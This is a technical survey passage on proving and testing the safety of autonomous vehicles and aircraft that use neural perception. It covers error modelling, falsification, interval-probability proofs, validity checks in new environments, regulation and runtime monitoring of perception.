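*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) derives an approximation for how far a vehicle's path deviates from the intended one when a network supplements a conventional controller. In one dimension, suppose the error in the network's parameters pushes the state by λ on each turn, and a fraction φ of any deviation remains after the turn. The deviation settles at λ / (1 − φ), which is 2λ for φ = 0.5 and 10λ for φ = 0.9. A stable controller therefore keeps the deviation finite but doesn't eliminate it.

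Other road users can add to the feedback. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), a car measures its errors in predicting how others will move and adds a safety margin based on those errors. The others react to the more cautious driving, so the old error measurements no longer apply. The paper therefore looks for a margin that is still right after the others have reacted to it.

For a camera-based vehicle, the remedy is similar. Engineers need to collect images with the final controller in the loop, include positions that the vehicle reaches only after a mistake, and measure again after any change to the controller.

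### Images chosen by an attacker

The rates so far describe images that nobody chose or altered to cause a crash. An attacker can search for a rare image that the network gets wrong, or make one. If none of 1,000 ordinary images violates the assumption, the violation rate among ordinary images is probably below 0.3 per cent, but an attacker needs only one image that does and can use it every time. Tests on ordinary images can miss this weakness because they may never include an altered road sign or a deliberately placed pattern.

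Nascimento and colleagues mention published physical-world attacks on perception, including one designed to crash a vehicle whose perception system combines several sensors. In their own simulations, missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by about five, even though the misses occurred at random times. An attacker could cause them when failing to detect a vehicle is most dangerous.

A defence against attacks on the image needs a claim that holds for every change in a specified set. Even if the claim is proven, it does not cover attacks outside that set.

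### Searching for the errors that matter

Many perception errors are harmless. When Nascimento and colleagues made the car misjudge the distances of all crossing vehicles by the same random factor, with errors of up to 100 per cent, they found no statistically significant rise in collisions, though their estimate of the effect was imprecise. Searching only for wrong distance estimates therefore turns up many that don't need fixing.

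In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) use the controller side to narrow falsification, the search for a run that breaks the requirement. Their main example is an emergency brake for a car that starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and the system relies on a camera with an image classifier to detect vehicles further away.

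1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one, and find the set U⁺ of starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision. A crash from any other start isn't the classifier's fault.
2. Replace the classifier with one that is always wrong, and find the set U⁻ of starts that are still safe. The starts in U⁺ but not in U⁻ form the region of uncertainty, where perception decides the outcome.
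3. Generate images that belong to this region and find those that the real classifier gets wrong.
4. Run the complete system with these images. A crash is a genuine counterexample. If there is none, the error was harmless and the search continues.

The first two steps need no images. For the third, Dreossi and colleagues placed a car in a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They chose 1,000 combinations, spread evenly to avoid the gaps that random sampling leaves, and tested two well-known classifiers on the resulting images. One, AlexNet, often missed cars in the middle of the road.

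At 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, a dim picture of a car in the middle of the road led to a collision. A similar picture at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres also led to one. When the researchers moved the car in that second picture to one side, AlexNet recognised it and the brake worked. At 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, the system avoided the collision despite the misclassification. The other classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the brake relies on radar at that distance.

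In a second study, a small network for detecting cows on the road classified 95 per cent of its validation images correctly. A search for images it misclassified varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image. Most of those it found led to collisions.

The second step can miss dangerous cases, because a classifier that is always wrong is not necessarily the most dangerous one. For example, a car might pass cones on the left and barriers on the right. If it consistently mistakes a cone for a barrier, it passes safely on the right, but if the label changes halfway, the car may hit the cone. This start belongs to both U⁺ and U⁻, so the search would skip it. Dreossi and colleagues also describe a version that omits the second step and searches all of U⁺, which avoids the problem but makes the search larger.

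Either version can still miss a failure. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that their method could provide a proof, at least for the generated images, if the first two steps used a verifier and if a systematic procedure covered the whole region of uncertainty.

### Finding out which part failed

After a simulated crash, an engineer needs to know whether perception, the controller or the environment model was at fault. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta give each component its own contract and check every contract against the simulator's ground truth. They apply this method to InterFuser, an existing driving system, on a simulated motorway. The perception contract allows an error of up to 2 metres in the position of other cars along the road, but no error in which lane they are in. The controller's contract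 requires it to brake whenever the estimated distance becomes dangerously short.

| Vehicle requirement | Component contracts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Met | At least one violated | A real fault that did no harm this time, a contract that is too strict, or a badly chosen safety margin |
| Violated | At least one violated | A fault in the component that violated its contract |
| Violated | All met | A mistake in the symbolic model, the framework or its connection to the simulator |

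The last row should be impossible if the contracts imply the vehicle requirement, so any case in it means there is an error in the proof or the set-up. Cases in the first row are useful because they expose faults before they cause a crash. Goyal and colleagues found component failures of this kind that could have led to a crash but did not.

In the middle row, a contract violation and a crash in the same run may be unrelated, for example if the violation came after the car could no longer stop. Replaying the run with perfect estimates, as in the first step of compositional falsification, would show whether correct perception could have prevented the crash.

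### Assumptions that papers leave out

An assumption must be written down before any of these checks can begin. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance for systems that combine software with physical processes. They extracted 423 assumptions and sorted them by subject, with some falling under more than one. Assumptions about models made up 53.8 per cent, while those about sensing and perception together made up only 8.5 per cent. Perception assumptions also appeared less often with safety guarantees than with guarantees of performance or feasibility.

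The survey also recorded what kind of formal language would be needed to express each assumption. Probabilities, distributions and statistics made up 14.1 per cent of the language features, and temporal logics 3 per cent. Expressing an assumption about persistent errors typically requires one or the other, since the assumption must describe how errors are distributed over time.

These numbers describe what the papers state, and don't show how many assumptions anyone tested. Some gaps may come from page limits, and some assumptions about perception may have ended up in the broad category for system models. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin recommend that researchers state limits on noise, missing data and delay, along with minimum detection rates for the objects that matter to safety. They also ask for a short analysis of how the guarantee changes as these limits tighten or loosen. For a vehicle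 that can survive four bad frames but not five, the list should also include the longest run of errors.

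## Testing the assumptions in a new environment

Suppose an engineer has measured a network's errors at one airport and has proved from them that the aircraft will probably stay on the taxiway. An airline wants to use the same system at a second airport, where the light, paint and concrete are different. Let E be the distribution of environment conditions under which the errors were measured, and E′ the distribution at the new airport. If the new concrete is no more slippery than the old, the controller and the equations of motion stay the same, so the proof about the controller still holds. The engineer has to find out whether the proof allows for the network's error rates in E′.

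If the proof assumes a single number for each error rate, that assumption will almost certainly fail at a new airport, because error rates differ between airports. The proof therefore has to cover a range of rates from the start.

### Probabilities with a lowest and a highest value

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call it restrictive to assume that probabilities are known exactly, and survey models that use sets of possible probabilities instead. One such model is the interval Markov decision process from the obstacle-detection study above, which gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a software paper for these models, calls a choice of probabilities for one state's transitions feasible if each lies in its interval and they add up to 1. An imaginary adversary makes a feasible choice for every state,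 which turns the model into an ordinary Markov chain. In a safety proof, the adversary makes the most harmful feasible choice.

As a made-up example, take a car at the right-hand edge of its lane.

| Estimate | Measured rate | Interval | Chance of staying in the lane afterwards | Most harmful feasible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right edge | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Centre | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
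| Left edge | 0.02 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The last column starts from the lowest rate in every row, which leaves 0.16 to distribute. The worst estimate, "left edge", gets as much of this as its interval allows, and "centre" gets the remaining 0.10. The car's chance of staying in its lane is then 0.948, compared with 0.973 at the measured rates. The two wrong estimates can't both reach their highest rates, because that would leave only 0.79 for the correct one.

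A model checker repeats this choice for every state, working backward from the end of the run:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = min over feasible p of Σ p(ŝ) Vₙ(s′).

Vₙ(s) is the lowest probability of success within n steps from state s, and s′ is the state that follows from s and the estimate ŝ. This procedure is called robust value iteration, and *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) names PRISM and Storm as tools that implement it. The adversary may choose new rates at every step, which creates harsher conditions than any airport with fixed rates would.

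### From old data to a bound on safety

Peper and colleagues build such a model from data and then test it against a new environment. The first half of their method produces the safety bound.

1. Divide the true states into tiles and the estimates into N bins. Place the vehicle in each tile, collect n estimates, and count how many fall in each bin.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each rate. If k of the n estimates fall in a bin, the interval runs from Beta⁻¹(α/2N; k, n − k + 1) to Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2N; k + 1, n − k). Here α is the permitted chance of error, and Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q.
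3. For each tile and bin, apply the controller and the equations of motion, and list every tile the vehicle could reach next. There can be several, because the model doesn't record where in its tile the vehicle is. The adversary chooses among these too.
4. Use PRISM to compute the lowest probability, 1 − β, that a run meets the requirement φ.

If the true rates lie inside the intervals, the real system is one of the cases that the adversary could have chosen, so it can't be less safe than the worst of them. This gives a guarantee with one probability inside another:

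Pr over training data [ Pr over runs in E (the run meets φ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability concerns the vehicle's runs, and the outer one concerns the random sampling of the training set. With α = 0.05 and 1 − β = 0.69, the bound is that at least 69 per cent of runs succeed, and the procedure yields a true bound for at least 95 per cent of possible training sets.

### Comparing new errors with the old intervals

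The engineer collects labelled estimates in E′. Peper and colleagues compute the probability, given these new data, that the new rates lie inside the old intervals, rather than running a significance test. Such a test could detect a difference from E, but finding none in ten images would be very weak evidence that none exists.

For each tile, the method starts with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of rates that add up to 1. All its parameters equal 1 at first, so every such set is equally likely. Each new estimate adds 1 to the parameter for its bin. In one example, 28 new estimates fall into four of 11 bins, with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7, so the updated parameters are 4, 8, 12 and 8 for those bins and 1 for each of the others. The method then draws many sets of rates from the updated distribution, called the posterior. The share of these sets that lie completely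 inside the old intervals is the tile's validity, 1 − γ.

If 1 − γ is the validity of the whole model, the second guarantee is

Pr over the posterior [ Pr over runs in E′ (the run meets φ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

Given the new data, we can be at least (1 − γ) sure that runs in the new environment succeed with probability at least 1 − β. The conclusion of the printed theorem refers to the old environment, but the proof is about the new one. The outer probability is now a degree of belief that depends on the starting distribution as well as the data.

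An example with a single state and two possible estimates, right and wrong, is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose 2 of 20 old images gave a wrong estimate, the car passes this state once, and a wrong estimate there always takes it out of its lane. The table gives the validity for three possible results from 20 new images.

| Confidence level of the old interval | Interval for the error rate | Proven safety | Validity with 2 new errors | With 6 | With 10 |
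|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 68.3% | 98% | 52% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% to 47.1% | 52.9% | over 99.9% | 93% | 39% |

A wider interval contains more of the rates the new environment might have, so validity rises. But it also lets the adversary choose a higher error rate, so proven safety falls. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their experiments when they varied α. The engineer should fix α before seeing the new data, or they may be tempted to widen the intervals until the new airport passes.

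Validity can be low because there are too few new images, even if the environment hasn't changed. If 20 of 200 old images gave a wrong estimate, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate is 6.2 to 15.0 per cent. New images with the same 10 per cent error rate give a validity of only 49 per cent if there are 20 of them, and about 96 per cent if there are 200.

Better perception can also lower validity. If none of 200 new images gives a wrong estimate, the validity for the interval from 1.2 to 31.7 per cent is only 8 per cent, because the new error rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. The test then rejects the model even though the car is safer than before. If an error can only do harm, the engineer could drop the lower limit on its rate.

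### A waypoint and a hill

In the first experiment, an agent starts at one corner of a 12 by 12 square and has 100 steps to come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) without hitting the barricades along two sides. Peper and colleagues imitated perception errors by adding random noise to the waypoint's position, without using a camera. They used 576 tiles, each 0.5 units wide, with 200 estimates per tile and α = 0.05. Across ten starting points, the proven safety ranged from 0.69 at the corner to 0.84 at (7.5, 7.5).

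They then collected 1,000 new runs in each of 14 environments, four unchanged and ten with a constant shift in the estimates. The validity in this table is the median over the tiles.

| Shift (units) | Runs that succeeded | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The other seven shifts also had a validity of 0. Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 therefore separates the shifted environments from the unchanged ones.

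The second experiment does use images. An underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. A vision network estimates its position from a noisy picture, and a neural network controller receives this estimate and the car's exact velocity. The model has 1,008 tiles, with 100 images per tile. Peper and colleagues report a proven safety of 0.9991 for each of two starting states, position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06.

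These two states don't test the vision network, because the bound would hold with any vision network or none. The goal is at position 0.45, and the car's top speed is 0.07 per step. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, the car reaches the goal in four steps from the first state and three from the second, even if the controller pushes it backward at every step.

The hill model was checked only against new data from the unchanged environment. All the evidence that the method detects a shift therefore comes from the task without a camera.

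### How far to trust the two numbers

The shifted waypoint environments were easy to recognise. Each shift was larger than the goal's radius, and at least 49 per cent of the runs failed. Peper and colleagues excluded shifts between 0 and 2.45 units because they couldn't label them conclusively. An environment counted as shifted only if the confidence interval for its success rate lay completely outside the model's range, which began at 0.58. So we can't tell from this experiment what validity the method would assign to an airport where success falls from 100 to 80 per cent.

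The median can also hide failing states, because nearly half of the tiles could have a validity of zero without affecting it. If glare spoils the estimates only near the edge of the taxiway, where errors matter most, the median may stay high while the aircraft is in danger. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little new data get low values even when nothing has changed. They describe the minimum over all tiles as the conservative choice, and their theorem applies to the most conservative version of the method.

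Even the minimum overstates the joint validity, because the proof requires the rates in all tiles to lie inside their intervals at once. If the tiles are independent, a joint validity of 95 per cent over 576 tiles requires about 99.991 per cent in each tile. But many tiles hardly affect safety, and Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating the new data on the tiles that carry the most probability in the safety calculation.

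The old intervals have a similar problem, because the method divides α among the bins of one tile but not among the tiles, although the guarantee covers the whole model. As printed, the algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred at least once. For the hill task, the exact interval for an estimate that never occurred in 100 images would reach 5.9 per cent. To cover all 1,008 tiles at once, as Scarbro and Mangal require for their intervals, it would have to reach 12.2 per cent.

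Another gap is in the third step, which applies the controller only at the corners of each tile and bin. The corners give the extremes if the next state rises or falls steadily between them, but with a neural network controller it may not. The controller might push right when the estimated position is 0 or 0.1 and left when it is 0.05. The model would then lack a transition that the real car can make. Peper and colleagues found all the observed behaviour in their models, but a rare transition could still be missing. For nonlinear systems, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the next state can change as the current one changes. A controller that jumps between commands has no such limit at the jump. For that kind of controller, the engineer can compute every command possible within a bin and work out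 where each one leads.

The safety figures for 0.5-unit tiles also disagree. The main results give 0.69 from the corner and at most 0.84 elsewhere, but a separate test of tile sizes gives 0.9998:

| Tile width (units) | Proven safety | Median validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Both tests use α = 0.05 and the same requirement. The paper gives the variance of the training noise as 0.5 in one place and as a range from 0.5 to 4.0 in another, and it doesn't state a starting point for the test of tile sizes. Less noise or a start closer to the goal could explain the higher figure. The validity also differs, at 0.406 compared with 0.65 to 0.78, so different settings are a more likely explanation than a misprint. The figures in this last table are probably comparable with each other but not with the main results.

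Tile size matters a lot. An agent that moves half a unit through a tile one unit wide may still be in that tile afterwards. The adversary can choose this outcome at every step, so the modelled agent never arrives. This probably explains much of the gap between the proven 0.69 and the real agent's success in every unshifted run. Only about a fifth of the model's transitions also occurred in the real system.

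The new runs are stronger evidence than the model in this case. A thousand successes out of a thousand show directly, with 99 per cent confidence, that at least 99.47 per cent of runs succeed. Testing tile by tile is more useful when the vehicle can't yet drive itself in the new environment, because somebody can still drive it by hand and record labelled images.

### Bright and dark taxiways

Sometimes the engineer can name the conditions that will change but not the order in which they will occur. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* splits the taxiing images into a bright set and a dark set, and counts a confusion matrix for each. TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. Each matrix has one row for each combination of position and heading, so unlike the original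 TaxiNet study, this one doesn't treat the two errors as independent. An excerpt shows how they differ:

| True state | Light | Estimated centre, straight | Centre, turned left | Centre, turned right | Inner left, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Centre, straight | Dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |
| Centre, turned right | Bright | 3 | 1 | 258 | 0 |
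| Centre, turned right | Dark | 188 | 23 | 84 | 0 |
| Inner left, straight | Bright | 45 | 39 | 3 | 475 |
| Inner left, straight | Dark | 203 | 765 | 1 | 125 |

In the dark, TaxiNet is strongly biased towards "turned left", which makes the controller steer right. Steering right is good for an aircraft in the inner left band, so the 765 errors in the last row are mostly harmless. But if the aircraft has already turned right, this takes it past the limit of 35 degrees. TaxiNet mistakes "turned right" for "turned left" in 23 of the dark images and only one of the bright ones.

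A scenario is a fixed number of steps under one condition, here 20 steps in bright or dark light. For each starting state s, PRISM computes b(s), the probability of a failure during the scenario, and A(s, s′), the probability of ending in state s′ without one. For two scenarios in a row, the failure probabilities are

b₁ + A₁b₂.

The aircraft can fail in the first scenario, or it can survive and fail in the second, which it starts from wherever it ended the first. PRISM has to analyse each scenario only once, and matrix multiplication then gives the result for any sequence of them.

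| Light in the two scenarios | Start in the centre, pointing straight | Start in the outer right band |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Average light throughout | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The aircraft starts as stated with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the calculation assumes the worst case otherwise. The model in the last row pools all the images and redraws the lighting condition at every step. For an aircraft that starts in the centre, this model overstates the risk in a bright run tenfold and greatly understates the risk in a dark run.

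### Chaining proofs when the order is unknown

A proof for one scenario can't simply be repeated, because a dark scenario may leave the aircraft near the edge, where the next one starts badly. The proof rule therefore uses an invariant precondition φ, a condition on the probabilities of the possible starting states. (This φ is different from the safety requirement above.) For every scenario that might occur, two things must hold:

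- If the starting probabilities satisfy φ, the scenario fails with a probability of at most ε.
- The probabilities of the final states, given that no failure occurred, satisfy φ again.

The probability of a failure in any sequence of k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification* illustrates this with a two-state system that fails with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. The condition φ is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst start φ allows has probability 0.7 for the first state and 0.3 for the second, and it fails with probability 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. (The paper prints 0.15, which is too low.) The surviving runs end in the two states with probabilities 0.58 and 0.42, or 0.37 and 0.63 if the starting probabilities are swapped, and both results satisfy φ. Since φ holds again after each scenario, a sequence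 of k scenarios fails with probability at most 1 − 0.83ᵏ. Without φ, the engineer would have to assume the worst state every time, and the bound would be 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

To find φ for the aircraft, the method picks a value of ε and defines φ as the condition that each scenario's failure probability is at most ε. A solver then checks whether the second requirement holds, and if it doesn't, the method tries a higher ε. For bright scenarios alone, ε = 0.01 works, so the probability of at least one failure in ten consecutive scenarios is at most 9.6 per cent. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, the paper reports a proof with ε = 0.306, which raises the bound to 52 per cent for two scenarios and 84 per cent for five.

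The aircraft also has to satisfy φ at the start. In the table, the failure probability for two dark scenarios from the centre is 55.1 per cent, above the 52 per cent bound. So a start that is only 90 per cent certain to be central doesn't always satisfy φ.

The same rule shows which conditions to exclude. In a simulation of a small racing car with a laser scanner, the scenarios are track segments. If left turns, right turns and straights can come in any order, the smallest usable ε is 0.74. Without left turns it is 0.13, and on straights alone it is zero. The authors warn that these probabilities come from very simplified models. The method also treats the measured error rates as exact, so it would be safer to give each scenario its own intervals.

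### From the simulator to the airport

For most of these systems, the first new environment is the real world, where labelled images are harder to get than in a simulator. Mitra and colleagues note that such images are still reasonably accessible in instrumented, controlled experiments. The engineer can treat the simulator as E and the real taxiway as E′, and test the old intervals as before.

The number of real images needed depends on the number of states. At 200 images per state, the 15 combinations of band and heading need 3,000 images, while a model with 576 tiles needs 115,200. The images should also be independent, so they have to come from many separate passes along the taxiway.

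*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in runway detection. Images of the same runway are so similar that a random split leaks information from the training set into the validation set. All images of a given runway have to go in the same set, or the test will measure performance on runways the network has already seen. The operational design domain is also narrow, covering only runways with distinctive markings in clear daylight and without adverse weather.

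Before paying for a test flight, engineers can run a cheaper test on runway images from several sources. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes a data set that draws on three virtual globes and on flight simulators. Engineers can train on some sources and test on another, and a large rise in errors would be a warning. A good result is weaker evidence, because the sources may all fail to show a dirty lens or a wet runway properly. The first version of the data set also included a smaller set of real landing videos.

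The equations of motion also need a check. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between the next state in a mathematical model and the average next state in a detailed simulator that includes random effects. The bound varies with the state and the command, holds with a stated probability, and doesn't apply to images. An engineer could add it, plus an allowance for random variation around the average, to the disturbance d in the controller-side proof. The proof would then cover motion in the simulator, but tests would still have to show that the real aircraft moves the same way.

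*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) statistically verifies an operating region for a controller in simulation, then tests the controller on real machines. It reports that the controller transferred reliably, but it lists a tighter link between the statistical result and real-world guarantees as future work, and its controllers don't use vision.

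### What regulators ask for

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted rules for automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them as UN Regulation No. 185. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must present a safety case, use validated virtual test environments and monitor vehicles in service. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A companion proposal for a global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

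According to a March 2026 session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. A manufacturer who proves a car safe with simulated images therefore probably has to argue in the safety case why the result applies on the road. A comparison of error rates in each state could be part of that argument.

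In aviation, the European rules are still proposals. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), lists proposed specifications for trustworthy AI from November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance from June 2026. It expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, along with controls on how the developer collects, selects and labels data and ensures the data are representative. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning, and their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

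EASA's earlier guidance resembles the tile method. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that applicants must show that their data are representative and that verification leaves no safety gaps in the operational design domain. The guidance suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes and checking data density and model stability. These hypercubes divide the operating conditions as well as the vehicle's state, so their number grows quickly. Ten parameters with ten ranges each give ten billion hypercubes, far too many to fill with labelled images.

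## Monitoring and correcting perception during operation

No set of tests covers every condition a vehicle will meet, so it helps to check perception while the vehicle is driving. A perception contract defines the set M(s) of estimates allowed when the true state is s. Raising an alarm when the estimate ŝ falls outside M(s) would require knowing s, which the vehicle relies on its camera to estimate. Mitra and colleagues give this as the reason contracts are of limited use in operation.

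### What a running vehicle can check

The simplest monitors, like the one derived from the weakest assumption for the taxiing aircraft, use only the estimates. Others check for implausible sequences of estimates. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for object detectors that detects flickering, where an object keeps appearing and disappearing from frame to frame. Such checks catch sudden jumps but miss constant errors. If a network's estimates are 0.4 metres too far to the left in every frame, they still change smoothly.

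A second sensor can catch a constant error. Suppose the lane-keeping car also has a crude position sensor that is always within 0.4 metres of the true offset. This is too inaccurate to steer by, because the car tolerates a uniform error of only 0.3 metres, but it can be used to check the camera. If the sensor reads 0.5, the true offset is between 0.1 and 0.9. A safe estimate must be at least 0.6 if the car is at 0.9, and at most 1.4 if it is at 0.1, so the monitor accepts only camera estimates from 0.6 to 1.4. This can cause false alarms. If the car is at 0.5 and the camera reads 0.5, the monitor rejects a perfect estimate.

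Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have used a laser scanner to check how a network divides an image into objects, and a second camera to find objects that a detector missed. These checks work for geometric quantities, but a simple sensor can't verify that a network has labeled an object correctly. Heavy rain may also cause the main sensor and the one checking it to fail at the same time.

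A monitor can also check whether the current image or conditions resemble those in the tests. TaxiNet's runtime guard is related but checks values inside the network. Ferreira and colleagues warn that an image's familiarity doesn't always indicate whether it is safe. They consider input monitoring effective when the operational design domain is clearly defined and the network is reliable inside it.

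The remaining option is to use the contract in reverse.

### From an estimate back to the possible states

The preimage of an estimate is the set of all states at which the contract allows it:

M⁻¹(ŝ) = {s : ŝ ∈ M(s)}.

If the observer conforms to the contract, the true state is always in the set M⁻¹(ŝ). Suppose the vehicle is at s under some condition e in E. Conformance means that the estimate ŝ = h(g(s, e)) lies in M(s), so s is in M⁻¹(ŝ) by definition. The vehicle can compute this set without knowing s.

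Of the two earlier contracts for the lane-keeping car, the narrow one allows errors up to 0.5 metres when the car is within 0.5 metres of the centre and up to 0.25 metres elsewhere. The wide one allows errors up to 1.2 − |s|.

| Estimate (m) | Possible offsets, narrow contract (m) | Possible offsets, wide contract (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.25 to 0.9 |
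| 1.2 | none | 0 to 0.9 |

The empty set in the last row is an alarm, because no position in the safe region could have produced that estimate under the narrow contract. Either the observer has violated the contract or the car has already left the region. The wide contract raises no such alarm. Its extra width did no harm when proving the controller safe, but in operation it makes the sets larger and faults harder to detect.

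Miao and colleagues use the preimage to correct the controller's input. Their method needs a risk function J such that any command that keeps a riskier state inside the safe region R also keeps every less risky state inside it. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest state in M⁻¹(ŝ) ∩ R. Since the controller is safe with perfect perception, its command would keep that riskiest state in R. The true state is in the same set, so it is no riskier, and the command keeps it in R too.

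This proof uses only the conformance half of the contract. If the contract were also correct for the original controller, the vehicle would already be safe and wouldn't need the correction. The method is therefore useful when perception is too poor for any conforming contract to be correct.

Distance to the vehicle ahead suits such a risk function, because braking that is hard enough at 20 metres is also hard enough at 30. Lane position is harder because there is danger on both sides. In one example, Miao and colleagues suggest using absolute distance from the lane's centre as the risk. Cars at the left and right edges have equal risk by this measure, but steering that keeps one on the road would take the other off it. The theorem's condition therefore fails, although the method may still work when the set of possible positions is narrow.

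### Cruise control in fog and rain

Miao and colleagues tested the correction in the CARLA simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. The estimates come from a depth camera and two older networks, YOLOv8n for the vehicle ahead and LaneNet for the lane. The 54 scenarios combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers.

With the true state as input, the car was safe in all 54 runs. With the networks, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 runs safe, and the original nine remained safe. The 33 corrected runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car wasn't safe merely because it crawled or stopped.

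To build the sets, they ran a safe controller for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. They then trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, to predict the state from the estimate. Running the network many times on one estimate gives different predictions, which together serve as M⁻¹(ŝ). On test data, the true state was in the set 91.2 per cent of the time.

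They explain the 12 remaining failures by non-conformance: the logs showed moments when the true state was outside the set. That is probably part of the explanation, but the results also depend heavily on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe before correction | Made safe | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 | 0 |

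All three controllers drove the same roads in the same weather with the same learned network. About 9 per cent of test states fell outside their sets, so non-conformance probably also occurred in many of the successful runs and the third controller tolerated it. Checking the logs of the 33 recoveries as well would show how much of the difference is due to the controller.

### How learning the inverse directly loses the proof

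The containment proof assumes that the observer conforms to a contract M. Miao and colleagues never construct M, because they learn the map from estimates to states directly. Defining M afterwards, by allowing an estimate at state s whenever s is in the learned set for that estimate, would make the proof circular. Conformance would then mean that the true state is always in the learned set, which is what the proof is supposed to show. The only support for containment is therefore the measured 91.2 per cent.

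Direct learning also makes the set depend on how often the training drives visited each state. Suppose a detector returns "30 metres" for 90 per cent of images taken at 30 metres and 5 per cent of images taken at 10 metres. A careful driver might record 99 images at 30 metres for every one at 10. Only about one in 1,800 training images with that estimate would come from 10 metres, so a network that predicts the state will rarely output 10 metres. A conforming contract must allow that estimate at 10 metres however rare such images are, so its preimage includes 10 metres. The training data came from a safe controller, so the most dangerous states were probably rare in them.

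An engineer can avoid this second problem by first fitting M with enough images from every state and then inverting it. With few state variables, a computer can search a grid of states and keep those whose allowed set contains the estimate, with a margin for states between the grid points. The inversion then adds no error, but conformance still depends on samples. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any data-driven construction has this weakness.

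### A quadcopter that measures again

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) is an earlier study of how a vehicle can use such a set when it has time to take another picture. Sun, Yang and Mitra landed a real quadcopter on a pad. The quadcopter estimated the pad's position by camera and got its own position from a motion capture system in the room. An inverse perception contract maps the quadcopter's state and the estimated pad position to a set that should contain the true pad position with high probability.

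The set is an ellipsoid {p : ‖C(p − c)‖ ≤ 1}. A small neural network outputs three numbers for the centre c and nine for the matrix C, which determines the size and shape. The training loss penalizes ellipsoids that leave out the true position or barely contain it. It also penalizes volume, since otherwise the network could minimize the loss by returning an ellipsoid as big as the room. The training data were 5,000 measurements from flights at varied positions and speeds.

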